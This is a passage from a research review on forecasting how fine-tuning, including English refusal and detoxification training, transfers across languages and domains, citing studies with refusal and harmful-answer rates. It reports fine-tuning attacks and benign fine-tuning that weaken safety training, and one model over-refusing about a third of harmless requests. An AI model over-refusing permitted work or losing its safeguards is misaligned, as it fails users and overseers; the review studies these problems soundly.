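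This matters for fine-tuning because developers can often control the amount of data. If they translate the same few thousand examples into every language, English loses any advantage from a larger dataset but keeps the one it gained in pretraining, when the model saw far more English. If a predictor was trained on a matrix that mixes the two advantages, developers can't use it to estimate how much of English's advantage will remain.

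### The best predictor depends on the task

Blaschke and colleagues compared predictors of transfer across 263 languages from 33 families. They tested parsing, tagging and topic classification (sorting sentences into seven subjects). For each target language, they correlated each similarity measure with the scores from different source languages, then averaged the correlations over targets.

Similarity in syntax was the best predictor of transfer for parsing, with an average correlation of 0.57, and for tagging, with 0.37. For a topic classifier that counted short strings of letters, the best predictor was overlap in three-letter strings, at 0.65. When the researchers converted the text to the Latin alphabet, the correlation for overlap in single characters fell from 0.49 to 0.11, because every language now used the same letters. Similarity in basic vocabulary became the best predictor, at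 0.61. The task and languages were almost unchanged, so changing the script was enough to change which feature predicted transfer best.

They also trained a topic classifier on the internal representations of mBERT, an early multilingual language model. No similarity measure then had a correlation above 0.27. Accuracy depended mainly on which languages mBERT had seen in pretraining:

| Languages in mBERT's pretraining data | Average accuracy |
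|---|---|
| Both source and target | 68.3% |
| Target only | 46.5% |
| Source only | 36.1% |
| Neither | 33.2% |

The number of annotated training sentences, by contrast, was almost unrelated to performance in parsing and tagging.

A moderate correlation can still be useful for choosing a source language. Parsers trained on the syntactically closest language were on average 7 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the best source. Trying the three closest languages and keeping the best reduced the gap to 3 points. Results from a similar task were an even better guide. Choosing the parser's source by its results in tagging left a gap of only 1 point, but choosing it by results in topic classification left a gap of 10 to 18 points.

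Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, extended the comparison to ten tasks and two larger multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5. They tested six separate distances, a simple average of the six, boosted trees trained on earlier results for the same task and model, and the common practice of always training on English. They measured the percentage by which the chosen source language fell short of the best one. The results below are for XLM-R.

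| Method | Topics, SIB-200 | Topics, Taxi1500 | Finding names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always English | 13.0 | 44.9 | 21.8 | 35.8 |
| Genetic distance | 23.9 | 63.1 | 18.2 | 32.1 |
| Typological distance | 27.6 | 46.0 | 16.7 | 32.6 |
| Average of six distances | 27.9 | 29.9 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained trees | 24.9 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 23.8 |

The best source language can differ even between tasks of the same type. SIB-200 and Taxi1500 both involve sorting text by topic, but English was the best source language for SIB-200 and a poor one for Taxi1500. Taxi1500 has 762 target languages, 726 of them with few digital resources, while SIB-200 has 185.

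Averaging the distances, which requires no training, made the results steadier across tasks. With single distances, the loss was between 12.5 and 36.6 percentage points higher on low-resource target languages than on high-resource ones. The averaging methods reduced this gap to about 15 points, and the trained trees removed it. Ng and colleagues recommend trained trees when results for the task already exist, and averaged distances when they do not. Only averaged distances are available for a new behavior that nobody has measured in several languages.

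### What this implies for refusal

None of these studies measured refusal or any other behavior of a chat model, and most don't address the question a safety team faces. Lin and colleagues, Blaschke and colleagues, and Ng and colleagues all fix the target language and ask which source is best. A developer who does safety training in English has already fixed the source and wants to know in which targets the training will work poorly. Blaschke and colleagues avoided comparing scores across targets because some languages' test sentences are harder to parse than others'. A correlation of 0.57 for syntax therefore doesn't mean that syntactic distance from English would identify the languages where English training works worst. Harmsen and colleagues' forest does predict scores for every target, but those scores measure pretraining loss.

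Syntactic similarity helps predict how well a parser will transfer because a parser's output is syntax. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize what the user is asking for and then decline. Recognizing the request resembles topic classification, and the mBERT results suggest that knowledge of the target language from pretraining would matter more for this step than grammatical similarity. If so, English refusal training should transfer best to the languages the model already knows best. This hypothesis covers only the recognition step, since a model might understand a harmful request in Yoruba and still comply.

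A low refusal rate is harder to interpret than a low parsing score, because the model may have answered the harmful request or may have misunderstood it and produced something useless. Weak knowledge of a language makes both refusal and competent help less likely, so predicted refusal rates alone could give the wrong ranking of languages by actual danger.

Cultural differences may also affect transfer. Communities differ in what they consider insulting, obscene or dangerous, and these judgments affect refusal, sentiment analysis and abuse detection. A measure of cultural similarity could therefore add information for these tasks that word order doesn't provide. None of the predictors compared here includes such a measure, although geographic distance may capture a little of the cultural difference.

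Tagging results predicted parsing results well, but topic results did not. This suggests that a developer would do better to start from a transfer matrix for a related safety behavior than from one for grammar. For example, measuring how refusal of weapons requests transfers between languages might help forecast how refusal of fraud requests transfers. The developer would still need to test that forecast on languages left out of the first matrix.

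## Do a model's internal representations predict cross-lingual transfer better?

Typological databases give the same distance between English and Hindi for every model, even if one model was pretrained on plenty of Hindi and another on almost none. That difference can be detected by measuring a model's representations, the vectors of internal activations it computes for an input at each layer. If a sentence and its translation have similar vectors at one layer, the layers above receive similar inputs, so training that changes the response to one is more likely to change the response to the other. Researchers call this similarity cross-lingual alignment, a term unrelated to aligning a model with human values.

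### Finding a sentence's translation

Bilingual sentence retrieval tests whether a sentence's nearest neighbor in another language is its translation. It requires the same sentences in both languages, which collections such as FLORES-200 provide for about 200 languages.

1. Run each sentence through the model and reduce its activations at one layer to a single vector. A common choice is the vector of the last token, or an average that gives later tokens more weight, because each token's vector in most current models reflects only the text up to that point.
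2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every English sentence and every sentence in the other language. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
3. For each English sentence, find the sentence in the other language with the highest cosine.
4. Count the share of these matches that are correct translations.

Here is an invented example with three sentences, in which Hindi 1 translates English 1, and so on:

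| | Hindi 1 | Hindi 2 | Hindi 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| English 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| English 3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The first two English sentences retrieve their translations, but English 3 retrieves Hindi 2, so the score is 2/3.

*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule, under which a translation pair counts only if its cosine is the highest in both its row and its column. The second pair now fails too, because Hindi 2 is closer to English 3 than to its own translation, and the score drops to 1/3. If the similarities were random, a pair would pass with probability 1/(2n − 1), where n is the number of sentences. That is 20% for three sentences but 0.5% for the 100 used in *MEXA*.

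### Cosine-based scores

A simpler alignment score is the average cosine of the translation pairs, which is 0.65 in the example. This score can mislead because a model's vectors often all point in roughly the same direction. Suppose every Yoruba translation had a cosine of 0.86 with its English original, and every mismatched pair had a cosine of 0.88. Yoruba would have a higher average than Hindi, but no English sentence would retrieve its Yoruba translation.

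Kargaran and colleagues found this problem in real models. Languages with high cosines for translations also tended to have high cosines for unrelated sentences. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, retrieval's correlation with accuracy across 116 languages was 0.93 for a Gemma model and 0.84 for a Llama model, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for average cosine. Across nine models, three tasks and two collections of translated text, the average correlation between retrieval and task performance was 0.90.

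*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 alignment scores on newer Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models in 44 languages. The best score for each model correlated with Belebele accuracy at between 0.70 and 0.97. In four of six cases, the best score was average neuron-wise correlation. For each position in the representation vector, this score correlates the values for a set of sentences with the values for their translations, then averages the correlations across positions. The researchers used these same results to pick the best score, so a developer who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat less accurate predictions.

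These correlations are much higher than the 0.58 that Harmsen and colleagues obtained from typology, but Harmsen and colleagues were predicting transfer from training, while Kargaran and colleagues predicted how well an existing model performs in each language. Kargaran and colleagues did keep English fixed and compare target languages, which is the comparison a safety team needs, but they didn't fine-tune the models and measure how far the change spread.

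### Is alignment higher where transfer succeeds?

Comparing items within one language rules out differences in pretraining data as an explanation. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) took questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly in English and sorted them by whether it also answered them correctly in another language. They did no fine-tuning, so transfer here means carrying over an existing ability.

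They used three measures of alignment. One, called DALI, joins the question text to each answer option. It counts an item as aligned if each combination is closer to its own translation than to the translation of the same question with a different option. A stricter version also requires translations to be closer to each other than combinations with different options are within one language. The third applies the retrieval rule to the question text alone.

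Testing the three measures on 11 combinations of language and benchmark gave 33 comparisons. Alignment was higher for the successful items in 30 of them, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, so the association is probably real. However, the comparisons are not independent, because the three measures use the same items and the Belebele questions are translations of one another. The results weakly support using alignment to forecast which individual answers will fail.

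Ravisankar and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether changing the model's internal representation of a question could correct its answer. They took 148 Belebele questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in Italian. While the model processed the Italian version, they replaced its activations at one token and one layer with those from the English version. Patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers.

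Some of these repairs could have come from copying the answer letter, since the English run already favored the correct one. As a control, the researchers patched in activations from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter. For 41.2% of the questions, only activations from the matching English question repaired the answer. This is better causal evidence than the correlations, because it shows that the Italian run often lacked information that the English run had. The result does not show that the alignment scores measure that missing information, and Ravisankar and colleagues say further work is needed to separate a question's meaning from the model's preparation of its answer.

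### Raising alignment without improving transfer

If poor alignment limits transfer, training a model to align its languages should improve transfer. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They used XLM-R, an encoder (a model that produces representations rather than text), and trained it on sentences and their translations in four language pairs, such as English and Kazakh, with different combinations of objectives. One objective moved the vectors of a sentence and its translation closer together, and another worked on individual tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on English data for part-of-speech tagging or topic classification and tested it in nine other languages.

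The table shows changes in percentage points from the original XLM-R for two of the seven combinations. A translation counts as retrieved if it is among the five nearest sentences. The retrieval figures are averages over the four models, and the other columns give the range across them.

| Alignment objective | Kazakh–English retrieval | Tagging, all weights tuned | Topics, all weights tuned | Topics, only final layer tuned |
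|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | +6 | +1 to +2 | −1 to 0 | +10 to +15 |
| Tokens only | −67 | −3 to +1 | −4 to −2 | −20 to −6 |

The token objective severely damaged retrieval, but after full fine-tuning the models tagged words almost as well as before. Retrieval predicted performance better when the researchers froze the encoder and trained only the final layer for topic classification. Full fine-tuning can change the representations, so a score measured beforehand may no longer describe the model.

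To look for an explanation, Veitsman and colleagues compared two gradients, the weight changes that would improve alignment and those that would improve the task. For the sentence objective, the cosine between them was 0.12 to 0.18 for topic classification and −0.10 to −0.01 for tagging. Across all the objectives, 27 of the 28 values for tagging were between −0.10 and 0.10, and the other was −0.78. A cosine near zero means a small step toward better alignment has almost no effect on the task. This fits the larger benefit for topic classification. However, the researchers calculated the gradients on models that had already gone through both stages of training, so the values offer an explanation after the fact rather than a forecast.

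The experiment covers one small encoder and tests whether raising alignment improves transfer, not whether alignment predicts it. A model without the extra alignment training may have both good alignment and good transfer in the languages it knows best. In that case, its alignment score would be useful for finding weak languages, even if raising the score through extra training didn't improve transfer to them.

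### Choosing a source language from representations

In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between languages inside a pretrained model. They represented each grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object, as the difference between the vectors of the two words. The distance between two languages was how far one language's set of these differences would have to move to match the other's. Across 24 languages, parsing accuracy tended to drop more in transfer between languages that were farther apart in the pretrained model.

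Calculating this distance requires grammatically annotated text in both languages, which many languages lack. Xu and colleagues therefore trained decision trees to estimate it from 116 features in the typological database WALS. They used the estimates to rank source languages for five new target languages and scored 77.0 out of 100 on NDCG@3, compared with 71.7 for URIEL's syntactic distance. For syntax, then, typology and internal representations contain much of the same information. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that internal mechanisms for syntax transfer better between typologically similar languages.

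*Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense, 2025) describes NNRank, a method that ranks source-language datasets without annotation. It runs text in the target language and in every candidate source language through a multilingual model and keeps each token's vector at the eighth layer. For each target token, it finds the five nearest source tokens and gives one point to the dataset each came from. The datasets with the most points rank highest. For the French word "probablement", the five neighbors came from Italian, English, Slovenian, Catalan and Portuguese, so each of those datasets got a point.

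In the hardest test, which had the most candidate languages, NNRank scored 44.5 on NDCG@5 for tagging with mBERT. LangRank, which uses language distances and dataset features, scored 9.0. For finding names, NNRank scored 44.1 and LangRank 25.9. Tagging accuracy averaged 73.4% with NNRank's five recommended sources and 58.7% with LangRank's. The released version of LangRank was trained on results from older kinds of models, but it still scored lower than NNRank after being retrained on mBERT's results.

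NNRank was less accurate for target languages that mBERT represented poorly. A sample of 25 token vectors was enough for a median of 92.8% of the full score, but the researchers drew those vectors from across a whole dataset, so a developer with only a sentence or two may not get the same result.

### Accuracy, cost and access

Ng and colleagues compared NNRank with other ranking methods, giving it 100 Bible verses per language. Trained trees came closest to matching the best source language's performance in 12 of 18 combinations of task and model, and NNRank came closest in the other 6. NNRank did better than the average of six distances in 10 combinations and worse in 8. On low-resource target languages, it had the largest median shortfall of the three methods.

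This comparison may understate how well a model's own representations predict transfer. Ng and colleagues forecast transfer in XLM-R and mT5 but took NNRank's vectors from mBERT, so the method had no information about the two models whose transfer it was forecasting. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that mBERT's vectors often gave the better rankings even for XLM-R, which suggests that the mismatch did not greatly hurt the forecasts for that model, but they did not test mT5.

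The methods also differ in what they require:

| Method | Access to the model | Language data | Earlier transfer results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of distances | None | Database entries | None |
| Trained trees | None, if results exist | Database entries | Same task and model |
| Sentence retrieval | Internal activations | About 100 translated sentences | None |
| NNRank | Internal activations | Unannotated text | None |

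Running a few hundred sentences through a model takes very little compute compared with fine-tuning it, so a developer with access to the weights can easily run representation-based methods. For trained trees, most of the work is in the earlier transfer experiments. An outside auditor who can use a model only through a chat interface would usually have to rely on language distances.

Representations have a clearer advantage when a model learns from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six models on seven tasks, with examples in one language and questions in another. Performance correlated much more strongly with internal alignment than with typological similarity, although the strength of the correlation varied by task and model. Like language distances, their alignment measure gives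 a pair of languages the same score in both directions, so it cannot predict when transfer works better in one direction than the other. The same is true of average cosine and Kargaran and colleagues' retrieval score. NNRank can predict this because it ranks the candidate source languages separately for each target language.

### Measuring before and after training

A forecast has to use representations from the model before fine-tuning, and how well these still describe the model afterward depends on the training. Xu and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on English, the distances between English and other languages were still roughly proportional to the original ones, but after fine-tuning on Polish, the distances from English no longer correlated significantly with their original values. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model to forget a relatively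 small set of examples left the similarity between English questions and their translations almost unchanged.

A measurement taken after training can help explain a result, but it may partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) notes that activations in two languages may be similar simply because the model reached the same correct answer in both. Similarly, if refusal training teaches a model to refuse a request in both English and Hindi, its activations just before the refusals may become more alike because the responses are now the same. High similarity at that point would not show that the transfer was predictable before training.

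To test whether retrieval predicts refusal, a developer would therefore choose the layer and scoring rule, score each language on the original model, and only then fine-tune in English and measure refusal rates. Researchers have already used retrieval in a similar way to predict how far detoxification (training a model to produce less toxic text) carries over to other languages.

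## Does safety training reach other languages, and could that have been predicted?

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran the most direct test so far. They trained six language models on English examples to produce less toxic text, then compared the drop in toxicity in each of 17 languages with that language's sentence-retrieval score. Toxicity fell across the languages, and tended to fall more in those with higher retrieval scores. The models are small and old by current standards, and later studies of refusal found more mixed results.

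### Detoxification in English

The researchers used DPO to train the models to prefer the non-toxic of two continuations for each of 24,576 English prompts. They then tested the models on about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, either translated by professionals or written for a particular language. They sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt and scored them with an automated toxicity classifier. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages. The last column gives the correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage fall in the toxicity of the worst continuation.

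| Model | Weights trained | Before | After | Correlation with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | All | 46.8 | 3.9 | 0.73 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | All | 45.6 | 6.3 | 0.59 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | LoRA | 49.2 | 14.5 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2, 7B | LoRA | 55.5 | 21.4 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | LoRA | 64.2 | 20.1 | not reported |
| Aya-23, 8B | LoRA | 56.8 | 23.2 | not reported |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. The smaller BLOOM model also stayed more toxic when they trained it this way than when they trained all its weights.

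Li, Yong and Bach examined mGPT's 196,608 neurons to explain the transfer. They found 36 that actively promoted toxic words, and some of these promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. Reducing the activity of these 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale. English DPO training also made these neurons less active in every language. In this model, English training reduced toxicity in other languages because the model used many of the same neurons to produce toxic text in each.

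If so, a language should benefit more when its toxic prompts have internal representations similar to those of the English prompts. To measure this similarity, the researchers ran the retrieval test on 200 translated toxic prompts and averaged the accuracy over mGPT's layers. Seven Romance and Germanic languages had the highest accuracy and the largest reductions in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

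The correlation of 0.73 is encouraging but imprecise. With no more than 17 languages, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the true uncertainty is larger because related languages are not independent cases. The researchers also calculated it on languages whose results they already had, so it doesn't show how accurate forecasts would be for held-out languages. A simpler predictor, the amount of text in each language in mGPT's pretraining data, might have done as well, since the four languages with the least text improved least. The toxicity classifier supported only languages with moderate or large amounts of text, so the study provides little evidence about languages such as Yoruba, where a forecast would be most useful.

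### Newer tests of refusal training

Detoxification may transfer to other languages more easily than refusal, because a model can become less toxic just by avoiding certain words and themes. Li, Yong and Bach contrasted their result with earlier work on refusal, including *The Language Barrier* (2024), which found limited transfer even to Chinese.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports the closest newer experiment. The researchers started from altered Llama models that no longer refused most harmful requests, and used DPO to teach refusal in different combinations of 12 European languages. They tested each model on 1,400 harmful questions per language. The table gives the percentage of questions that received a harmful answer. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the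 low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Refusal training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English training alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, a much broader transfer than the earlier refusal studies found. However, the starting models came from chat models that had already learned to refuse, so the training may have restored an old multilingual behavior instead of creating a new one.

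The remaining gap in the 70B model is large for some languages. After English-only training, the model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of questions in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages almost closed the gap, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so the variety of languages may not explain all of the improvement.

Typology would not have predicted these gaps well. Czech and Slovak are closely related and almost equally distant from English, yet the rate was 3.2% in Czech and 13.5% in Slovak. Results from the smaller model would have helped only a little. Across the 11 languages other than English, the rank correlation between the two models' rates after English-only training was 0.46, and Slovenian, the worst language for the larger model, was one of the better ones for the smaller model. The original chat model's rate in each language correlated with the rate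 after English-only training at 0.78 for the 70B model, but only 0.34 for the 8B model. With 11 languages, only the 0.78 correlation is clearly distinguishable from chance.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained separate copies of the 8B model, each on a single language. Training on English produced the lowest rates of harmful answers across languages, while training on Latvian or Lithuanian left the highest rates in other languages. Every language had the same number of fine-tuning examples, so dataset size does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the model was pretrained on more English.

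None of the refusal studies described here, including the one by Krasnodębska and colleagues, ranked languages by retrieval before training and then checked that ranking afterward. Li, Yong and Bach's correlation has therefore not yet been replicated for refusal.

### Can English test results stand in for other languages?

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested an assumption that a developer might make instead of forecasting, that a model that is safe in English is also safe in other languages. It tested eight open models on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection in 60 languages and 500 from the WildGuard collection in 44. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

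| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
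| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Two of the models have almost no gap between languages, so weak safety outside English is not inevitable. GPT-OSS achieved its low rates partly by refusing too much, since it also refused 31.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the HarmBench ones, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5.

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that English results do not predict safety in other languages. Olmo, for example, gave harmful answers to none of the English HarmBench requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. However, the rank correlation between the eight models' English and translated rates of harmful answers is 0.79 on WildGuard, compared with 0.33 on HarmBench. English tests can therefore help identify the safer models, but they don't show how unsafe a particular model will be in other languages.

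The researchers also rewrote some requests around local groups, events and institutions. Some of the rewritten requests drew harmful answers when the plain translation did not. But on average, the local versions of the HarmBench requests drew harmful answers less often than translations in seven of the eight models. The two averages cover different sets of requests, so this doesn't show that local detail makes models safer.

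These are finished models, and their developers may have used safety data in many languages, so the results show where safety is weak but not how far the effects of English safety training alone would have spread.

### Refusal and the separation of harmful prompts

To refuse only harmful requests, a model has to represent them differently from harmless ones. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured both refusal and this internal difference in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024. The compliance rate is the percentage of harmful prompts the model did not refuse.

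| Language | Compliance rate | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

A prompt's separation score, called a silhouette score, is its average distance to prompts of the other kind (harmful or harmless) minus its average distance to prompts of its own kind, all divided by the larger of the two distances. If a harmful prompt is on average 8 units from other harmful prompts and 10 from harmless ones, its score is (10 − 8)/10, or 0.2. The table gives averages over all prompts, and a value near zero means the two groups overlap heavily.

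Compliance rises as separation falls, except that Bashkir and Tajik swap places. If the five languages are ranked by rising compliance and by falling separation, the two rankings differ by one position for each of these two languages. The squared differences therefore add up to 2, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24), or 0.9. If both rankings run from low to high, the correlation is −0.9.

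Five languages are too few to establish the relationship. Random orderings of five items produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. Ranking the languages by how much digital text each has would also give nearly the same order, without access to the model's activations.

More importantly, Ivanova measured the separation after safety training, which may have pushed harmful and harmless English prompts apart. Poor translation could produce the same pattern. Ivanova used machine translation and checked the translations without native knowledge of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik. A garbled prompt would be harder for the model to recognize as harmful, and even a useless answer to it would count as compliance.

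A real forecast would have to use separation measured before safety training, and testing it would take many more languages and more than one model.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured a related property in three finished models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the average difference between activations on harmful and safe prompts, separately in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They then measured how much of the English difference appeared in each of the other languages, where 100% would mean all of it.

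The score was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in half of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Swahili's score was negative in Mistral and Qwen2.5, so a language's score can depend heavily on the model. Requests rewritten to fit the local culture gave similar results to literal translations. The researchers examined the models' activations but not their answers, so they didn't show that the models would comply with these requests.

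### Entanglement and shared pathways

Two studies from August 2026 examine how safety and language interact inside models. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each active on only some inputs. For eight languages and three models, they identified the five features most closely associated with harmful responses and the five most closely associated with the language itself. They call the two sets entangled if both push the model's activations in similar directions.

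In the last third of the network, the average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.30 for Llama, 0.34 for Qwen and about 0.1 for Gemma. Changing safety features should therefore be more likely to disturb the output language in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also used the similarity of safety features between languages to predict the side effects of an edit. They replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones while the models answered in Vietnamese. The similarity between the two sets of features was 0.81 in Qwen, 0.22 in Gemma and 0.03 in Llama. The share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. This matches the predicted order, but three models would match it by chance one time in six.

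They suggest calculating entanglement before deployment. This may help developers predict whether a safety edit will disrupt a model's language, but that is different from predicting which languages will benefit from safety training. In all three models, the late-layer safety features for English were the least similar to those of other languages, which might suggest that English training transfers poorly, but English was the best training language for Krasnodębska and colleagues' 8B Llama model.

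In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for "safety pathways", groups of neurons in successive layers that work together when a model refuses harmful requests but not when it answers ordinary ones. They compared the English pathways with those of nine other languages and found that models already tended to be safer in languages that shared more pathways with English. Like Ivanova's separation scores, these measurements come from models that had been through safety training, so the overlap may be a result of successful transfer.

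Miao and colleagues then fine-tuned only the weights associated with the English pathways, less than 1% of the total, on harmful requests and safe answers in several languages. They also removed one language at a time from a Gemma model's training data and tested the model on that language. Averaged over five languages, the rate of harmful answers fell from 3.66% to 0.66% on one set of requests and from 10.10% to 3.87% on another.

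| Held-out language | Before training | After training on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 13.65 | 2.86 |
| Bengali | 13.02 | 7.30 |
| Korean | 10.16 | 1.90 |
| Hungarian | 9.21 | 4.44 |
| Afrikaans | 4.44 | 2.86 |

The table gives the second set. Nepali and Bengali are related and started at almost the same rate, but Nepali improved much more. The exact size of these gains is uncertain because another table in the paper gives a different starting rate for Bengali, 20.32%, for the same model and benchmark. Miao and colleagues show that safety can spread to languages outside the training data, but did not test whether pathway overlap before training predicts how much each language gains.

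### Do unwanted behaviors cross languages too?

*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) reports that training on deliberately harmful data in one language raised the rate of unsafe answers in every other language tested. Harmless data is more likely to surprise developers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites evidence that teaching a model a new language from harmless text can weaken its safety training.

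Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this side effect in six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless examples in English and translate them into eight other languages, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each language. They measured how often the copies complied with 440 harmful requests. The table shows compliance rates in English for three of the models.

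| Model | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Harmless Hindi data made Gemma and Llama less safe in English than harmless English data did. In Qwen, compliance with harmful requests fell, possibly because fine-tuning damaged such a small model overall. A developer who tests only in English can also miss a loss of safety in other languages. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on Portuguese lowered compliance in English but roughly quadrupled it in Portuguese.

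Hawkins and colleagues checked whether the amount of online text in the training language could predict the change in compliance. When they tested in English, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, and none was statistically significant. When they tested in the language of the training data, two of the six correlations were significant, at 0.70 and 0.84. In those two models, compliance tended to rise more after training on languages with more online text.

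The researchers also calculated how far fine-tuning had shifted the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts in each model's activations, but this measure was no better a predictor. Small shifts went with more compliance in the two Llama models and with more refusal in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models. A developer can also measure the shift only after training.

The study tested each copy on harmful requests only in English and in the copy's own training language, so it covers only some pairs of training and test languages. It can't show, for example, whether training on harmless Hindi data makes a model less safe in Greek.

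There is much less evidence on whether emergent misalignment spreads across languages. No study appears to have trained a model on narrowly flawed data in one language and measured broad misalignment in others. The shared neurons in mGPT make this spread plausible, but toxic wording is a much simpler behavior than broad misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that common tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment, and that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. A multilingual test would need to address both problems, especially in languages the model already handles poorly.

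## How well can spread from one domain to another be predicted?

A behavior can also spread between subjects within one language, for example from medical advice to cooking. Long before anyone tried to forecast this for unwanted behavior, researchers tried to predict similar changes in accuracy, such as how much worse a classifier trained on book reviews would do on reviews of kitchen appliances. They first based their predictions on the distance between the two domains. A later method predicts a model's performance in the new domain from its performance in the old one, and in 2026 researchers extended it to unsafe advice and sycophancy.

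### Measuring the distance between two domains

The simplest measure, as with languages, is vocabulary overlap. Another, the proxy A-distance, uses a classifier trained to tell which of the two domains a text comes from. If e is the share of new texts that it gets wrong,

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

Suppose the classifier sorts 200 new reviews, half about books and half about appliances, and makes 20 mistakes. Its error rate e is then 0.1, and the distance, 2(1 − 2e), is 1.6. If it makes 60 mistakes on 200 book and film reviews, e is 0.3 and the distance is 0.8. The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes.

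Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, used such distances to forecast accuracy loss. They measured how much accuracy a classifier trained on one domain lost on several others, then fitted a straight line relating the loss to the distance. They used this line to predict the loss on a new domain with no labeled examples. For example, if accuracy fell by 4 percentage points at a distance of 0.8 and by 12 points at 1.6, the predicted loss at a distance of 1.2 would be 8 points.

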